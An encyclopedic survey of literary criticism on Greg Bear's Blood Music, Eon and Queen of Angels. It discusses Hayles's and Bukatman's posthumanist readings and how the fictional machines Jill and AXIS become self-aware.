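# Academic criticism of Greg Bear's posthumanism and machine-mind fiction

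## The three novels and what critics mean by the posthuman

Greg Bear (1951–2022) was an American science fiction writer whose novels put minds in blood cells, the memory of a city, and a probe at another star. Literary scholars have used three of them, *Blood Music* (1985), *Eon* (1985) and *Queen of Angels* (1990), to think about the posthuman, meaning a being, or an idea of the person, that no longer fits the traditional picture of the human. Their arguments concern how minds arise in these books and what then happens to the individual. They also disagree about whether Bear was celebrating the technologies he imagined or warning against them.

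Bear wrote mostly hard science fiction, which tries to base its plots on known or plausible science. In the SF Encyclopedia entry *Bear, Greg*, John Clute thinks it is hard to overrate how important the six novels Bear published between 1985 and 1990 were to the genre. The three novels discussed here are among those six. The criticism is hard to follow without knowing their plots, so the summaries below give away the endings.

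### Blood Music

*Blood Music* began as a novelette in the June 1983 issue of *Analog*. The novelette won the Nebula and the Hugo, the two best-known American science fiction awards. Arbor House published the novel in April 1985. It was a finalist for both awards but won neither, though its French translation won the Prix Apollo in 1986.

Vergil Ulam, a brilliant and undisciplined researcher at Genetron, a biotechnology company in La Jolla, California, has spent two years turning living cells into computers without permission. When Genetron finds out and fires him, he destroys his records and injects himself with a batch of altered lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell). He plans to recover them later, but after two weeks he still has no laboratory and it is too late. *Blood Music by Greg Bear* (Hawley, 2019) lists the first signs as a craving for sweets, better eyesight and a better sex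 life. The cells keep evolving inside him, then start to rebuild his spine and change his metabolism. In *How We Became Posthuman*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (1999) describes them breaking into his brain within days and realising that Vergil and the universe are not the same thing. He hears them as music in his blood, and later as words. These intelligent cells are called noocytes, from the Greek for mind.

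Edward Milligan, a doctor and old friend of Vergil's, finds Vergil and his girlfriend turning into shapeless flesh and kills him to prevent an epidemic. The cells spread anyway, because a handshake is enough to pass them on. The noocytes quickly reorganise almost everyone in North America into brown sheets of tissue that lie across the landscape.

Bear follows two people whom the cells have not yet absorbed. Michael Bernard, a consultant to Genetron, knows he is infected and flies to Germany, where he isolates himself in a laboratory while protesters demand his death. The cells talk to him, and eventually he lets them take him. In what they call the Thought Universe, he meets a reconstructed Vergil and recognises that no one there really dies. Suzy McKenzie, a young woman in Brooklyn with an intellectual disability, is left alone in New York after the cells absorb her family. With great effort,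 the cells build copies of her relatives, which they can sustain only briefly. The copies tell her that she can choose whether to change and has nothing to lose but her loneliness. Finally, a copy of Suzy steps out of a mirror and takes her hand to keep her company while she changes.

Whether the book describes a paradise or a conquest depends a good deal on how free these choices are. Hawley says the cells respect the decision of humans who resist. In Hayles's less flattering account, the cells delay with Bernard because he could not join any other colony from inside a sealed room, and with Suzy because they have not yet worked out her unusual blood chemistry. Nobody seems to give the millions who dissolve first a choice.

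The ending depends on invented physics. Gogarty, a British scientist who visits Bernard, believes that nothing exists except information, and that minds help to fix the laws of nature by observing and theorising. There were too few humans to strain the universe, but a billion trillion thinking cells are using up the flexibility it needs to accommodate them. To prevent a collapse, the noocytes shrink until they leave ordinary matter altogether and continue as pure intelligence. The remaining humans cope as best they can in a mildly disordered world.

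Almost none of this later material was in the 1983 story. In an online reader review titled *Blood Music*, Thomcat (2025) describes the original as body horror with a fairly final ending, and places that ending less than halfway through the novel. The rest is in effect a second book with new characters. An early review, Kirkus Reviews' *Blood Music*, complained that the additions diluted a splendid story with uninvolving subplots and vague explanations. That may be a fair judgement of craft, but posthuman readings of *Blood Music* depend mostly on Suzy's choice, Bernard's transformation and the departure from matter, all of which are in the added half. Conclusions that critics draw from these scenes therefore do not apply to the novelette.

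### Eon

Bluejay Books published *Eon* in August 1985, and it was nominated for the Arthur C. Clarke Award in 1987. Bear followed it with a sequel, *Eternity* (1988), and a prequel, *Legacy* (1995).

In the early twenty-first century, an asteroid appears near Earth. It has the exact outline of Juno, a known asteroid, but much less mass, because someone has hollowed it out into seven enormous chambers. Two of them hold empty cities, whose libraries record a nuclear war that has not yet happened on the Earth outside. The builders were humans from the future of another timeline. The Americans bring in Patricia Vasquez, a young theorist, to make sense of the asteroid, including the seventh chamber, which has no far end and opens into the Way, a corridor that apparently goes on for ever. Soviet troops, angry that NATO has kept the asteroid's secrets from them, attack it. The nuclear war happens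 after all, and the explorers from both sides are stranded.

The builders' descendants live in Axis City, a million kilometres down the Way. Some choose to carry implants that store their memories and personality. Citizens can send out partial copies of themselves to act for them and later take back the copies' experiences. After a fatal accident, the implant, if someone recovers it, can be used to restore the person in a new body. Many citizens are allowed only two such restorations, after which they live in City Memory as uploads, minds running on a computer. Others keep a body but give up the human shape. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Eon* calls the inhabitants "decidedly posthuman" and questions how much human nature they can still have.

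These people are divided politically over technology. The Geshels embrace new bodies and longer lives, while the Naderites, named after the American consumer advocate Ralph Nader, distrust most of the technology. Bear had already set the two parties against each other in a 1978 story, "The Wind from a Burning Woman". In *Eon* they finally separate when the Jarts, alien enemies from farther along the corridor, open a gate into the heart of a star to flood the Way with plasma. One section of Axis City accelerates down the corridor to nearly the speed of light, creating a shock wave meant to destroy the Jarts and shield everyone else. The Naderites and some of the Geshels leave the Way in the other section and, with the hollow asteroid, go into orbit around an Earth in nuclear winter. Mind uploading arrives as a catastrophe in *Blood Music*, but in *Eon* it is a long-established practice with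 parties for and against it.

### Queen of Angels

*Queen of Angels*, which Warner Books published in July 1990, was a finalist for the Hugo, Campbell and Locus awards. According to Bear's website, the novel is set in Los Angeles in 2047, when advances in psychology have made crime rare. The main advance is "therapy", in which doctors use microscopic machines to turn patients into well-integrated, productive personalities. A small class of "high naturals" have minds so well balanced that they need no treatment. The therapied get the best jobs and the untherapied are increasingly marginalized, so therapy is close to compulsory for anyone who wants a career, even without a state order. An illegal group, the Selectors, punishes people by more violent means.

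Four plots run side by side. In the first, the police detective Mary Choy, a high natural with a body extensively remade by nanotechnology, hunts the poet Emmanuel Goldsmith, who has murdered eight people. Her search takes her to Hispaniola, a Caribbean state whose ruler refuses to impose therapy and relies on punishment. Richard Fettle, an untherapied writer and friend of Goldsmith's, has to come to terms with the murders. Martin Burke, a disgraced pioneer of psychotherapy, gets the chance to enter Goldsmith's mind through a kind of virtual reality he calls the Country of the Mind.

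The remaining plot has little to do with the murders. AXIS, a space probe whose mind is part machine and part living tissue, finds life on a planet of Alpha Centauri. On Earth, the scientist Roger Atkins works with a computer called Jill. He and four colleagues have copied large parts of their personality patterns into it. Both projects aim to create a self-aware machine, and by the end the probe and its counterpart on Earth have both become self-aware.

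### The critics' terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from Hayles, who treats the posthuman as a point of view and lists four assumptions that tend to go with it. The first is that information matters more than the material that carries it, so having a biological body is an accident of history. The second is that consciousness is a minor, late product of evolution, wrongly taken for the whole person. The third is that the body is the first prosthesis anyone learns to use. The fourth, and most important to her, is that there is no essential difference between a human being and an intelligent machine. Hayles is reporting these assumptions, and she spends much of her book arguing against the first.

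The posthuman in this sense is a way of thinking, so it doesn't require an implant. The shape-changing citizens of Axis City are obviously posthuman. But Burke and his colleagues in *Queen of Angels* hold that no unified human consciousness exists, only a leading personality meshed with lesser routines. On Hayles's definition, a person who thinks of himself or herself this way is posthuman even in an ordinary body.

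The posthuman displaces the liberal humanist subject, the person as a separate, autonomous individual who owns and directs himself or herself. Hayles takes the idea of this subject from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who found in Hobbes and Locke a picture of the individual as "essentially the proprietor of his own person or capacities". She does not regret its loss, and notes that feminist and postcolonial critics had already shown how often this supposedly universal person was a white European man. In *Blood Music*, Bernard expresses this idea of self-ownership when he tells the cells he is afraid they will steal his soul, and they answer that they have already encoded it.

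Embodiment is the view that a mind depends on its particular body and cannot survive as information alone. Hayles came to it through her dismay at the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined a robot surgeon stripping a brain layer by layer and copying its contents into a computer, where the patient wakes up exactly the same as before. City Memory in *Eon* can preserve citizens who have died only if Moravec is right. For anyone who accepts embodiment, whatever runs there is at best a different kind of mind from the citizen who died. The reviewer at Kara.Reviews raises the same worry, asking whether we are still ourselves without the hormones and chemicals that made us.

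Emergence means that a system of many interacting parts develops a property, such as a mind, that no single part has. The noocytes are the usual example, but whether they are a good one depends on which summary is followed. In Hayles's summary, every cell becomes as intelligent as a human, so each part already has a mind. According to Kirkus Reviews, the cells of Vergil's body surpass him by working together, which fits the definition. Bear seems to want both individual and collective minds, since the thinking cells later combine into a larger consciousness.

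Critics' posthumanism differs from transhumanism, the programme of improving human beings by technology. Glenn (2019), in *Diamond Age 75 (6)*, defines transhumanism as the premise that humankind can or will evolve beyond its present physical and mental limits, and he puts *Blood Music* in that tradition. The label fits the early chapters well, where Vergil gets sharper eyes and a stronger body but is still Vergil. Transhumanism can keep the liberal subject, a self that owns its body, and improve the body it owns. Critical posthumanists doubt that such a self ever existed. Hayles goes further and argues that dreams of leaving the body behind continue the liberal tradition, which had always treated the body as something a person has rather than something a person is. By that reasoning, a Geshel who moves into City Memory to escape death may still be a liberal subject.

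### Three ways of reading Bear

Theory-led critics start from a concept and read the novel in terms of it. In *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, a review of Hayles's book, Murphy says Hayles aims to put embodiment back into the discussion of cybernetics and human evolution. *Blood Music* is one of four novels Hayles uses to do this. She places each on a diagram built from two pairs of opposites, presence and absence, and pattern and randomness. *Blood Music* represents mutation, the effect of randomness on a living body. This approach can show what a novel shares with the science and philosophy of its time, and where it conflicts with them. The drawback is some looseness about the novel's details. Hayles writes that Vergil swallows his cells, whereas Hawley and Kirkus Reviews both say he injects them, though this doesn't undermine her argument.

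Close reading follows the scenes, wording and subplots of a single novel. It suits *Queen of Angels*, where the story of AXIS and Jill can seem expendable until the reader compares it with what Burke believes about human minds. The method can establish what the characters claim about consciousness and whether the novel's events support those claims, but it is a poor guide to whether Bear usually held the same views.

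Some critics study Bear's career or genre more broadly. Luckhurst's *Catastrophism, American Style* (2007) discusses Bear's novels as a group, under the theme of catastrophe. In *Cyber against punk*, Blatchford places *Queen of Angels* between hard science fiction and cyberpunk, the 1980s fiction of hackers, corporations and oppressive technology, and suggests that hard science fiction can be read as conservative propaganda and cyberpunk as radical propaganda. Critics who take this wider view can notice, for instance, that Bear was writing about the dispute between the Naderites and Geshels seven years before *Eon*, so his interest in it went beyond one plot. They have less room to discuss individual passages.

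None of these methods measures how readers respond. A critic who finds Suzy's farewell consoling or sinister is making an argument about the text, and we would need a survey to learn how many readers feel the same. Reviews are a weak substitute. Kirkus Reviews called the novel "woefully ragged and aimless" and Thomcat gave it four stars out of five, but these are the opinions of only two readers, forty years apart.

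## Blood Music read through theories of the posthuman self

Hayles spends about five pages of the tenth chapter of *How We Became Posthuman* on *Blood Music*, trying to explain how Bear could present the end of the human body as good news. She argues that his characters seem to keep nearly everything a liberal humanist subject would fear losing. This explains the book's appeal well, but several of the scenes she quotes suggest that the characters don't really keep these things.

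### The semiotic square

Hayles borrows her diagram, the semiotic square, from the linguist A. J. Greimas, who used it to work out how a concept depends on its opposites. Greimas thought the relations in it were inevitable, but Hayles uses it mainly as a stimulus to thought.

The top two corners are presence and absence, the usual terms for bodies and objects. The bottom two are randomness and pattern, which come from information theory, where the order of a message matters more than what carries it. She doesn't treat the two pairs as opposites, because each can describe something the other misses. For instance, a gene is physically present in a cell, but someone could preserve its pattern without the cell by writing the sequence on paper.

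Hayles then draws two diagonals. She labels the one from presence to pattern "replication", because both involve something continuing, and the one from absence to randomness "disruption". She combines the two corners on each side of the square into a new term, and assigns a novel to each of the four new terms.

| Corners combined | New term | Novel | Hayles's question, in brief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
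| Presence and absence | Materiality | *Galatea 2.2*, Richard Powers | What if a computer behaved like a person? |
| Presence and randomness | Mutation | *Blood Music*, Greg Bear | What if people's own parts became conscious and took over? |
| Absence and pattern | Hyperreality | *Terminal Games*, Cole Perriman | What if people had to work as parts of some other being? |
| Pattern and randomness | Information | *Snow Crash*, Neal Stephenson | What if people had to behave like computers? |

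*Blood Music* stands for mutation because its posthumans are created by radically remaking human bodies. The fit is imperfect, since Vergil alters his cells on purpose and the cells, once intelligent, redesign their hosts on purpose too, so chance plays little part. The randomness Hayles points to comes at the end, in the "gentle kind of chaos" that the departing noocytes leave behind.

*Terminal Games* is a murder mystery set partly on an online network. Its villain, a clown called Auggie, looks like one user's animated character but is a mind made up of many users, who lose their own identities when they join him. One user says under hypnosis that he is "just a cell". Hayles pairs the novel with *Blood Music* because it reverses that book's premise of cells taking over people, and because anxiety about where a body ends drives both plots.

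Blood Music and Perriman's novel also both use mirror images, with opposite effects. In Blood Music, Suzy's double steps out of the mirror to comfort her. Perriman's heroine, Marianne, faces two killers in identical costumes who move like a person and a reflection, and she can stay herself only by doing something they can't predict. Hayles concludes that whether the posthuman is welcome tends to depend on whether it seems to preserve agency. The contrast between these two novels is real, but two novels are not much evidence for a general rule.

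Hayles mistakenly writes that Vergil swallows his cells, and Murphy corrects her by citing the page on which he injects them. The injection would have suited Hayles's interest in boundaries better, since a needle goes through the skin.

### What the cells offer

Hayles reads the conversations between humans and cells as Bear's way of comparing the two conditions. Suzy has felt slow and alone for most of her life, and her rebuilt relatives tell her that they now have constant, rich contact with millions of other minds. Hayles argues that, compared with such minds, all humans are slow and communicate only in roundabout and uncertain ways. She treats Suzy's loneliness as a figure for the human condition, writing that "in this sense we are all Suzys" and that we cling to our autonomy as if it were a drug.

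Bernard is quick-witted and Suzy is slow, but he makes the same decision. Hayles reads his sealed laboratory as an image of the separateness of every human being. The cells have already encoded his soul, and they offer to encode his personality as well and "complete the loop". He accepts and sends back reports as he changes. In one, he is inside his own blood, feeling the fluid in the cells that now make him up.

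This reminds Hayles of the biologist Humberto Maturana, for whom a living thing is the process by which it keeps producing itself. But Bear's cells have to expand, not just maintain themselves as Maturana's organisms do. They warn Bernard that they can put off changing him for only so long. Hayles compares them to an economy that must keep consumption growing or collapse, and says they act like "good capitalists" in search of new territory, even if they lack the individualism that usually goes with capitalism. She makes the comparison in passing, but it weakens the cells' case by giving them a motive to make their offer sound attractive.

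Gogarty's claim that nothing exists except information ought to trouble Hayles more. She calls his theory a "weird-science blend" of the uncertainty principle in physics and social constructivism, the view that people collectively make what they take to be reality. But the plot supports his theory. The novel's most advanced beings eventually give up matter, and the humans who still have bodies count for almost nothing. Hayles likens the noocytes to the cellular automata (grids of simple units that change according to their neighbours) that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin used to try to describe the universe as a computation. Elsewhere in her book, she attacks this ranking of information above bodies. She points it out in *Blood Music* but doesn't press the objection, perhaps because she is more interested here in what happens to the self.

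### Does anyone survive as an individual?

Hayles concludes that Bear's posthumans stand for an "improbably idealized combination" of individuality and perfect community, with immortality added. She doesn't say that Bear makes this combination believable. People lose their human shape and their uniqueness, but the values of the liberal subject remain. That subject, she writes, "may have shrunk to microscopic dimensions" without entirely disappearing.

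Whether the characters survive their transformation depends partly on what copying can preserve. When Bernard insists "I am Bernard", the cells reply "There are many BERNARD". Hayles suspects that Bear prepares readers for this with Jerry and John, twin brothers whom the cells have also left unchanged, and whose subplot leads to nothing. One of them tells the other "you are me, brother". But the comparison with twins is weak, because when one twin dies nobody supposes that he has survived as his brother. Suzy's copy raises the same difficulty. She comes to keep Suzy company, which she could not do if she *were* Suzy. For a moment two women with the same memories are holding hands, and they could in principle go separate ways. The copy may preserve Suzy's memories and character, and that may matter a lot to her, but it doesn't follow that Suzy herself will survive.

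Bernard has a better claim than Vergil to survive, because he changes gradually and keeps reporting as he does so. Vergil's friend killed him, and Hayles describes what Bernard later meets as an image that the cluster of noocytes "that used to be Vergil" produces for Bernard's benefit. The phrase "used to be" suggests that the cluster is no longer Vergil.

Hayles's view of embodiment also counts against the self's survival. Drawing on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, she writes in the previous chapter that "human mind without human body is not human mind". A defender of Bear could reply that the noocytes have bodies, though very strange ones, while they cover North America, but this reply no longer works once they leave matter behind.

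Autonomy is even harder to defend. Inside Vergil, antibodies attack and kill any cell that resists central control. Vergil says that "it's not just a dictatorship" and that the cells effectively have more freedom than people because they vary so much. Hayles rightly finds this somewhat incoherent. Variety among the cells doesn't make any of them free to refuse an order, and by saying "not just", Vergil admits that it is partly a dictatorship. He is also a poor witness, since the cells are rebuilding him as he speaks.

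Hayles says each of these cells is as intelligent as a human being, so when the immune system destroys one for disobedience, it is an execution, though nobody minds the loss of a cell in an ordinary body. The noocytes' society may have become milder by the time Bernard joins it, since the scene with the antibodies comes early. The reconstructed Vergil tells Bernard that its members can be, learn or think whatever they wish, but he doesn't mention leaving in the speech Hayles quotes.

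Hayles's use of Suzy also has problems. Hayles calls her "retarded", and the metaphor depends on her disability, since it likens humans beside the noocytes to Suzy beside other humans. This makes reluctance to change look like a symptom. Someone might have good reasons for valuing a separate self, but in Hayles's version people hold on to it because they are "too stubborn and slow" to accept something better. The cells are also partly responsible for Suzy's isolation, because they absorbed her family. Bernard's case supports the general point without relying on disability, but he is locked in a laboratory. Like Suzy, he has no human company left to lose when he decides.

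The blood chemistry that delays the cells is linked to Suzy's disability, so her particular body protects her when almost every other body on the continent has succumbed. Hayles believes that minds depend on particular bodies and could have explored this link, but she turns Suzy into a symbol for everyone. Murphy complains that embodiment in Hayles's book stays remote from bodily markers such as race and gender. He doesn't mention disability, but his complaint applies here as well.

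### Suvin's "naive fairytale"

Discussing the reconstructed Vergil's promises, Hayles quotes a harsher critic, Darko Suvin, from an essay published in the journal *Foundation* in 1989. In a revised version, *On William Gibson and Cyberpunk SF*, Suvin (1991) calls *Blood Music* "a naive fairytale" under a misleading layer of biotechnology and thriller. He says it relies on popular wishes that the people we love not be dead and that we can put right our past mistakes, and he finds its philosophy and politics dubious. Hayles adds immortality to these wishes.

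Suvin makes the charge in one sentence, saying it "would be easy to show" but not demonstrating it. He is arguing in that passage that the writers labelled cyberpunk have little in common, and he admits to having read only some of Bear's work.

The rest of the essay suggests how Suvin might have argued. He dislikes the ending of Gibson's *Mona Lisa Overdrive*, in which two lovers withdraw into cyberspace, because he thinks a place where lovers go after all their real defeats is better described as the domain of a friendly Death. The same description could apply to Bear's Thought Universe, where Bernard meets a dead man and learns that no one really dies. Suvin also regrets that cyberpunk lacks any utopia that is collective, public and of this world. Bear's utopia is collective, but the noocytes leave this world, and people reach the utopia by infection rather than by acting together.

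"Fairytale" seems a reasonable description of the Thought Universe, but applied to the whole novel it leaves out the antibodies and the cells' compulsion to expand, which few people would wish for.

### Bukatman and the dissolving body

Hayles looks for what remains of the individual after the change, while Scott Bukatman (1991), in the *Science Fiction Studies* article *Postcards from the Posthuman Solar System*, is more interested in the attraction of losing individuality. He argues that contemporary science fiction and horror use the body to show how electronic technology is redefining the human subject. His main examples are J. G. Ballard's *Crash* and Bruce Sterling's stories of rival posthuman factions. He mentions the noocytes in a single clause near the end and names neither Bear nor the novel there.

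That clause depends on the Body without Organs, an idea from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. They oppose the organism, the fixed organization of the organs into a whole, rather than the organs themselves. A body that escaped this organization would also dismantle the self, and could fuse with the world in a multiplicity beyond the choice between one and many. Deleuze and Guattari call the Body without Organs a limit that people forever approach but never reach. Bukatman sees the body's dissolution into noocytes as one manifestation of this transcendence, along with fusion with electronic space and the half-man, half-fly who gradually loses his organs.

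This account suits some of Bear's scenes better than Hayles's does. "There are many BERNARD" is less puzzling if we don't have to choose between one Bernard and several. But the cells break up Vergil's organization and install their own, with central control, working teams and antibodies to deal with resistance, so by Deleuze and Guattari's standard they look like another organism.

Bukatman also says that even the imagination can only approach this state. His example is David Cronenberg's film *Videodrome*, which has to end when its hero shoots himself in the head. Bear keeps narrating after Bernard has begun to dissolve, which may be why the individual comes back, since somebody has to say "I am Bernard". Hayles observes that human language presupposes an actor with definite boundaries, and that Bear tries to get around this by inventing a language and typography for the cells. So the liberal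 subject may survive in *Blood Music* partly because it is very hard to tell a story without one.

Bukatman's *Terminal Identity* (1993) extends the argument to book length. The title refers both to the end of the conventional subject and to a new subject that forms at the computer terminal or television screen. Gordon reports in a review, *Posthuman Identity Crisis*, that the book includes *Blood Music* in a section on technology penetrating the human body, which also covers the Terminator, RoboCop and the rock band Devo. Both the article and the book describe cyberpunk as offering a transcendence that is also a surrender. Gordon thinks Bukatman strains for an upbeat ending.

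Bukatman and Hayles differ most over why the change appeals. Hayles argues that Bear can present the noocytes favourably because autonomy and individuality seem to survive. Bukatman thinks the attraction is the dissolving itself, and that people really do give something up. The two critics also classify the noocytes differently. Bukatman groups them with existence behind a screen, while Hayles's semiotic square separates mutating flesh from simulation. Her distinction is useful because the noocytes are wet, brown living matter for most of the novel. Bukatman's "surrender" seems closer to what happens to Bernard and Suzy, although he supports it with only a clause, where Hayles cites scenes for her view.

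### Hayles's later view of cells

Hayles now argues that all living things have some cognitive ability, even ordinary cells such as bacteria. In *When We Became Posthuman*, Damiani's (2025) interview with her about Hayles's book *Bacteria to AI*, she says that living things take in information from their surroundings, interpret it and act on it, and that none of this requires consciousness. She also says that humans are collectivities of organisms as much as individuals, because they cannot live without the microbes inside them.

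Hayles doesn't discuss *Blood Music* in the interview, but her view changes what seems strange about it. Bear's cells begin to matter only when they think like people. On Hayles's present account, ordinary cells already have some cognition, and Vergil was a collectivity before he injected himself. In 1999 she described the noocytes as turning "autonomous organisms" into flowing brown sheets, but she would presumably now say that the organisms were less autonomous than they thought.

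Hayles does not conclude that individuals are an illusion. She argues that Anna Karenina must be acting as an individual when she decides to throw herself in front of a train, because her microbes will die with her. This example raises the question for *Blood Music* of whether a person can still act against the interests of the cells that make up their body. Bernard could have done so in his laboratory, when he was infected but still human. Once he is a cluster among the noocytes, it is hard to see how he could, if the antibodies still kill whatever resists.

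## Queen of Angels read closely: how a machine becomes self-aware

In *Blood Music*, Vergil wants cells that can compute and creates a conscious mind by accident. In *Queen of Angels*, Roger Atkins is trying to create one deliberately, and for most of the novel he fails without knowing why. Machines in his world have long surpassed people at calculation and memory, and they have done basic investigative and creative work for decades. His computer, Jill, is more versatile still but lacks self-awareness, which the novel's researchers consider the most obvious sign of full artificial intelligence.

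A 2011 doctoral thesis on postcyberpunk (a disputed label for fiction after cyberpunk that also weighs technology's benefits) reads this plot closely. Its author finds it feeble as storytelling but thinks the novel's idea of a person depends on it. Scientists who want to build a self must first decide what their own selves consist of, so the machines reflect how their makers see themselves. He concludes that Bear thinks people are made out of other people. That fits Jill well, but it is much harder to apply to AXIS, the probe that becomes self-aware alone.

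### A mind without a centre

Burke and his colleagues deny that human consciousness is unified. They describe a primary personality surrounded by lesser routines, which they call subpersonalities, talents and agents. Each routine is an incomplete personality and can normally take control only by coming forward and meshing smoothly with the primary one.

Burke also thinks of the mind as layered. His methods cannot reach the upper layers, where people differ most. The lower layers are similar enough in everyone that he can interpret another person's through his own, which is how he can enter the murderer Goldsmith's mind. The thesis suggests that engineers could also copy this shared lower structure into a machine. That is a sensible guess, but it doesn't quite match what Atkins does, because the personality patterns in Jill sound more like the individual material Burke cannot reach.

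Another part of the theory is feedback, in which a system registers its own state, responds, and then registers the result. One passage calls the feedback loop "half the secret of existence" and adds that "a loop does not have a center". If so, there is no single place in Jill where the self will appear. But even a thermostat has feedback, so the loop has to do something more specific.

Matthews (2023), in *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, describes a possible mechanism for self-awareness from neuroscience, the "efferent copy", which is a signal the brain sends itself to tell its own actions from outside events. This loop marks a boundary between self and world. Bear seems to have something similar in mind in the novel's recurring riddle about why the self-aware individual looked in the mirror. One answer is that it wanted to define its limits.

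Atkins compares Jill to an unborn child with five parents. The thesis concludes from this that identity is a kind of library of other people's memories and experiences. It cites John Locke, who held that a person stays the same through continuity of consciousness, even if the substance that carries it changes. Locke's account gives this conclusion little support, because having Atkins's memories would make Jill the same person as Atkins only if Jill were conscious of those experiences as its own. Near the end, Jill tells Atkins that it carries "models of yourself and others", along with models of human history and culture, and that these define it. Jill is referring to Atkins as someone else. Much of Jill may be made from his patterns, but Jill has not become Atkins, and he tells it that he suspects it is an individual.

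### Complexity and revenge

Bear's scientists had expected self-awareness to follow almost naturally once a machine was complex enough, but it hasn't. If a very complex system can behave intelligently without being self-aware, then complexity and fluent behaviour don't prove that a human being is self-aware either. One passage suggests that a good many people might be little more than "convincing automatons".

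Matthews distinguishes the view that consciousness begins when a brain passes a tipping point from the view that all living things have some degree of it. Jill's long failure to become self-aware counts against a tipping point that depends only on complexity. It doesn't show that awareness comes in degrees, because in the novel, waking up is still an event that Atkins can wait for.

The thesis compares Bear with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose books of 1979 and 1992 argued that artificial intelligence had been promised but not achieved. Dreyfus saw early successes followed by unexpected difficulties in game playing, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition. Machine abilities have since gone far beyond what he described, though whether any machine is conscious remains disputed. The comparison is not very close, because Dreyfus doubted that computers would become intelligent,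 whereas Bear grants them intelligence from the start and asks what else they would need to become self-aware.

Jill's own proposal is odd and rather interesting. It has been studying justice and retribution, and it reports that if someone harmed its system, it could not conceive of wishing them harm in return. It suspects that this is because it isn't self-aware, has no sense of self-worth and therefore has nothing to offend. It then asks whether the key to self-awareness lies in contemplating revenge. (The thesis credits this speech to Atkins, but only the machine could sensibly talk about harm to "my system".)

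The proposal looks circular because Jill needs a self to resent an injury, yet hopes to get a self by thinking about resentment. It is less circular if Jill only has to think about revenge without feeling it. To understand why a person wants revenge, Jill would have to model an offender, a victim, and the victim's belief that the harm should not have happened to *them*. If Jill then put itself in the victim's place, it would represent itself as something that another agent can wrong. This might give the feedback loop the content it lacks, though it would still leave open whether Jill has subjective experience.

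The thesis treats the hypothesis as Bear's doctrine, saying that for him the self might begin with a sense of justice. I don't think a question Jill raises about itself is enough to support that claim, especially when the novel's clearest account of an awakening involves no injury.

### AXIS alone

AXIS finds life at Alpha Centauri, but nobody it can talk to. It reasons that self-awareness is a relation both to one's own existence and to the existence of others, and that "out here, there are no others". It can think only of itself, becomes "less than before", and then becomes aware that it is nothing. Kirkus Reviews wrote in its review of *Queen of Angels* that AXIS becomes self-aware in its loneliness and despair.

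The thesis holds that identity requires the presence of others, but soon afterwards calls AXIS perhaps Bear's best experiment because it becomes self-aware without them, simply by recognising its own limits. AXIS's solitary self-awareness is a serious problem for the first claim, and the thesis doesn't reconcile the two.

They can be reconciled, though doing so weakens his theory somewhat. AXIS is alone when it wakes, but humans designed it and gave it a language. It also already has the idea of an other. Without that idea, it could not notice that it is alone or feel lonely. So other people may be needed to form a mind like this, even if nobody has to be present when it becomes self-aware.

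The thesis tends to conflate identity, which is who someone is, with self-awareness, which is knowing that one exists. Jill gets a lot of its identity from its makers long before it becomes self-aware, and AXIS seems to lose some of its identity just as it becomes aware. Once the two are separated, the library theory is a reasonable account of where Jill's character comes from, but it does not explain why either machine becomes self-aware.

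One of Matthews's examples suggests that longing for others could be what makes a machine self-aware. Elefsis, the artificial intelligence in Catherynne Valente's *Silently and Very Fast*, senses other machines on a network it cannot enter, and its first feeling is wanting to reach them. AXIS's case is bleaker because it has nobody to reach. In the last answer to Bear's mirror riddle, the self-aware individual looked in the mirror to confirm that it was not nothing. AXIS looks and decides that it is nothing, which can't be quite right, because something has to exist to reach that conclusion.

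Other people inside a mind can also do harm. Burke's team think that Goldsmith has lost his primary personality, probably after extreme trauma, and that a subpersonality now dominates him. His abusive father is part of the cause, and Burke catches something of the illness by entering Goldsmith's mind. Jill and Goldsmith both carry other people within them, but Jill becomes an individual, while Goldsmith's state is close to possession. Having many sources is therefore not enough to make a self, and something has to hold them together. The thesis acknowledges that the novel never explains how this happens, in brains or in machines.

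### What Bear told his readers

Bear discussed some of this on his website sixteen years after the novel came out. In *Minds that only mimic complete self-awareness* (Horner and Bear, 2006), a reader named Edmund Horner asked about Goldsmith and characters in Bear's later novel *Dead Lines*, who seem ordinary but have lost important human faculties, and whether this was a deliberate theme.

Bear answered that problem-solving intelligence without overt self-awareness was a "pretty consistent theme" in his work. For example, he said that most of his own writing got done well below his conscious perception. He suggested that social animals need self-awareness to model their place in a group and how others will react to them. Without it they may lose certain inhibitions, which could be one explanation among several for serial killers and corrupt politicians.

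This supports the social reading of AXIS's speech, since a tool for living in groups would be of little use at Alpha Centauri. But Bear complicated the idea later in the same discussion. A reader with Asperger's syndrome objected that people like her often miss social cues without being sociopaths. Bear placed himself somewhere on the same curve and added that psychopaths can be "incredibly attuned" to other people's behaviour while having little or no compassion. If so, killers don't lack skill at modelling other people. They may lack compassion, or some inner awareness that social skill doesn't reveal, but Bear didn't say which is missing in Goldsmith.

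Remarks like these are good evidence that Bear recognised the theme as his own. They are weaker evidence of what he intended in 1990, because he was answering a leading question long afterwards. They can't establish whether the novel makes its machines convincing, still less whether a real machine could be self-aware. Bear also told Horner that human beings are like no machine anyone has ever designed or conceived. That is hard to reconcile with Jill's origins, and it shouldn't take precedence over the novel itself.

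### Therapy and free will

In the same exchange, Bear argued that determinism had a practical flaw, since nobody could build a computer that would predict everything a person does. Complex systems are their own most efficient computers, so the only way to find out what they will do is to watch them. People are therefore fairly unpredictable, and may sometimes exercise free will within a limited range of choices. By that standard, the therapy in *Queen of Angels* ought to worry him, because it makes people steadier and presumably easier to predict.

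In a 1994 article, Blatchford argues that Bear borrowed the imagery of cyberpunk but turned its radical themes into conservative ones. He writes that Bear "seems uninterested in encouraging critical perspectives" and seems unaware of anything wrong with joblessness or thought control. In his reading, the population has lost its free will and nobody resists. Even Mary Choy, who looks like a cyberpunk heroine, is part of the ruling system because she is a police officer.

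The thesis does not find this credible. It argues that Bear contrasts the therapied United States with Hispaniola, ruled by Colonel Sir John Yardley, and examines the benefits and drawbacks of both without taking sides.

Blatchford is wrong about whether anyone resists. Goldsmith's circle of artists refuse therapy because they think natural blemishes are necessary to art. Yardley's assistant Soulavier tells Choy that she is a lackey with no control over her fate. He also describes how employment agencies in America, where about 65 percent of people have had some form of therapy, screen out those who decline it. Bear would probably not have written these scenes if he had no interest in criticism.

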